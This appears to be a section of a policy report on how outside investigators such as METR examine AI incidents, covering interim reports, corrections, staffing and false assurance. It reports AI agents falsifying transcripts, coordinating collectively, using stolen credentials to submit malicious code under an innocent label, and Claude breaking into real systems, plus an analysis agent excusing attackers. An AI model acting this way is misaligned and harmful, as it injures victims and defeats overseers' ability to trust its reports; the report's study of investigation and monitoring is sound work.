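### How the investigators' picture changed

The Hugging Face inquiry is good evidence that early conclusions can mislead. After its second visit, METR's team could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in the agents' messages, and the team thought it meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit, the team learned that it was part of an agent's name and usually referred to an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. A confident report after the second visit might have missed one of the group's main organisers.

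The falsified transcripts were also easy to miss, and an early search for deception did not find them. Follow-up work led METR to run a dedicated search on the third visit, which found the 96 cases but missed others, including falsification by the agent that had founded the message board.

Other early findings held up better. METR had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in the smaller set of transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same set more thoroughly and traced six, but METR's conclusion that most of the activity was missing from the set was still correct. An interim report can safely include a finding that would still be true if the numbers behind it were far off.

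### Relying on a participant to read the evidence

Some of METR's mistakes came from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took some time to notice these errors and expects that others remain. It also lacked time to read much of the final analysis from three of its twelve main searches.

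Sol also judged other agents poorly, which was a subtler problem. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label. The copy of Sol reviewing the transcript did not say explicitly that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to look again, and that agent suggested the first reviewer had perhaps been too harsh, because the other attackers on the message board had approved the plan.

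METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. METR also worried that reading about agents colluding could have made Sol more likely to collude. It thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read so much material in the days available, so without AI the investigators would have had to study far less of the incident.

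Investigators can reduce this weakness by checking samples themselves and using a second model from another developer. Suppose Sol finds 96 falsified transcripts and the second model finds 90, with 80 in both lists. If the models make mistakes independently, the estimated total is

96 × 90 ÷ 80 = 108.

Together the models have found 106 cases, so they have probably missed about two. If the lists had only 45 cases in common, the estimate would be 192, and about 51 would be missing. Models trained in similar ways may overlook the same cases, so the true number could be higher. But even a rough estimate would help readers judge how much to trust the search.

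### Interim reports, replies and corrections

Disclosing quickly made Anthropic's first account of its own incidents less accurate, but preparing to share evidence with outsiders later improved it. In July, the company relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026) describes. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR.

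Anthropic also changed its explanation of the behaviour. In July, it stressed the faulty test setup and wrote that Claude "did what capture-the-flag exercises train cyber experts to do". By September, it had concluded that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

Waiting until September would still have been worse, because the first three victims would have gone another six weeks without knowing that anyone had entered their systems. They needed dates and credentials, which Anthropic had, but could have waited for an explanation of Claude's motives. An interim report should focus on facts that recipients can act on and leave most judgments about motive until later.

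When investigators give an uncertain judgment, they should state how uncertain it is. METR did this in November, warning that the true increase in Anthropic's speed could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this figure was very uncertain. It treated staff members' own guesses, which ran as high as a twelvefold gain in working speed, as very weak evidence. Infobae's headline included the estimate of a doubling but not the range. Investigators can't control headlines, but they can put the range in the same sentence as the estimate.

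A developer's right of reply doesn't have to cause much delay. OpenAI returned comments on METR's last two drafts, the first in about one day and the second in about three. When comments are private, though, readers can't tell which changes corrected an error and which softened a criticism. McCandlish replied after METR had published, so readers could compare his view with METR's. Investigators should accept private comments on factual errors and secrets, and ask the developer to make any other objections in public.

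Corrections should go to everyone who received the earlier version, with the old wording beside the new. Otherwise a regulator might act on a mistake that investigators have already fixed.

Too much caution also does harm. Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR's investigation of the break-ins would initially last eight weeks, until early November. In early December, METR's home page still featured no report on them. METR and Anthropic may have extended the work, or the evidence may be difficult. The victims and other developers could learn the reason from a one-page progress note.

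### Too few investigators

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers and is short of talent, not money. At the time it had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard. According to UA.News, six companies signed the White House accord on outside evaluation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. If each took six people from METR, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 people, about as many as METR employed.

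A team of six may be too small for even one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that a team that size would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some things unreviewed. He compared it unfavourably with the large, rotating teams that examine big banks. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called METR's access to Anthropic the best news he had seen all week, and it can be a real improvement even if most of the company goes unexamined.

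METR's staffing limits how many inquiries it can complete. The Hugging Face inquiry took three people about four weeks, from first visit to publication. If METR assigned 12 people to nothing else, in four teams of three, they could complete roughly 50 inquiries a year at that pace, or about 25 if each took eight weeks. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. METR's staff also have other work. METR's *Updates* list six publications between 22 September and 5 November, including a model evaluation and two reviews of Anthropic's risk report.

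Most incidents will therefore get only the developer's own investigation. Outside teams should take the most serious cases and those involving new kinds of behaviour, along with a random sample of incidents that developers have labelled minor. If one label in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. Without the random sample, developers could control what investigators see by how they label their incidents. Smaller developers also need some access to investigators, or their incidents will go unexamined because no team is nearby.

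The shortage of investigators weakens the objection that wider sharing would deter developers from offering incidents for investigation. If developers offer 30 incidents and teams can investigate only ten, losing ten offers does no harm as long as the remaining incidents are equally important. The shortage also makes sharing more valuable, because other developers cannot easily commission their own inquiry to learn the same lesson.

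### When a good report reassures too much

People may also mistake a limited investigation for a full one that found no problems. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had to ask people not to regard its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as an audit of GPT-4 or Claude. Those projects were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

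A favourable report is more reassuring when the investigators were more likely to find any problem that existed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious weakness, and investigators would find it 60% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to about 15%. If the agreed scope excludes half the places where the weakness could be, they would find it only 30% of the time, and a clean report lowers the chance only to 23%. A reader who ignores the scope may conclude that there is no serious weakness.

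Krell has seen security audits in which a small team found real problems wherever it had time to look, and the rest was "sampling error dressed up as assurance". A developer has little reason to correct readers who assume that the unexamined areas are sound. OpenAI included METR's assessment in its answer to Congress, although the assessment did not cover the company's safeguards or its response to the incident.

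Investigators should list what they did not examine beside their main findings, and contracts should require developers to repeat those limits whenever they cite the report. Readers also have more reason to trust METR's favourable findings when they know that it publishes unfavourable ones. Keeping favourable reports private would make false assurance worse, because a developer could still announce that outside experts had looked at its systems, and nobody else could check how much they had seen.
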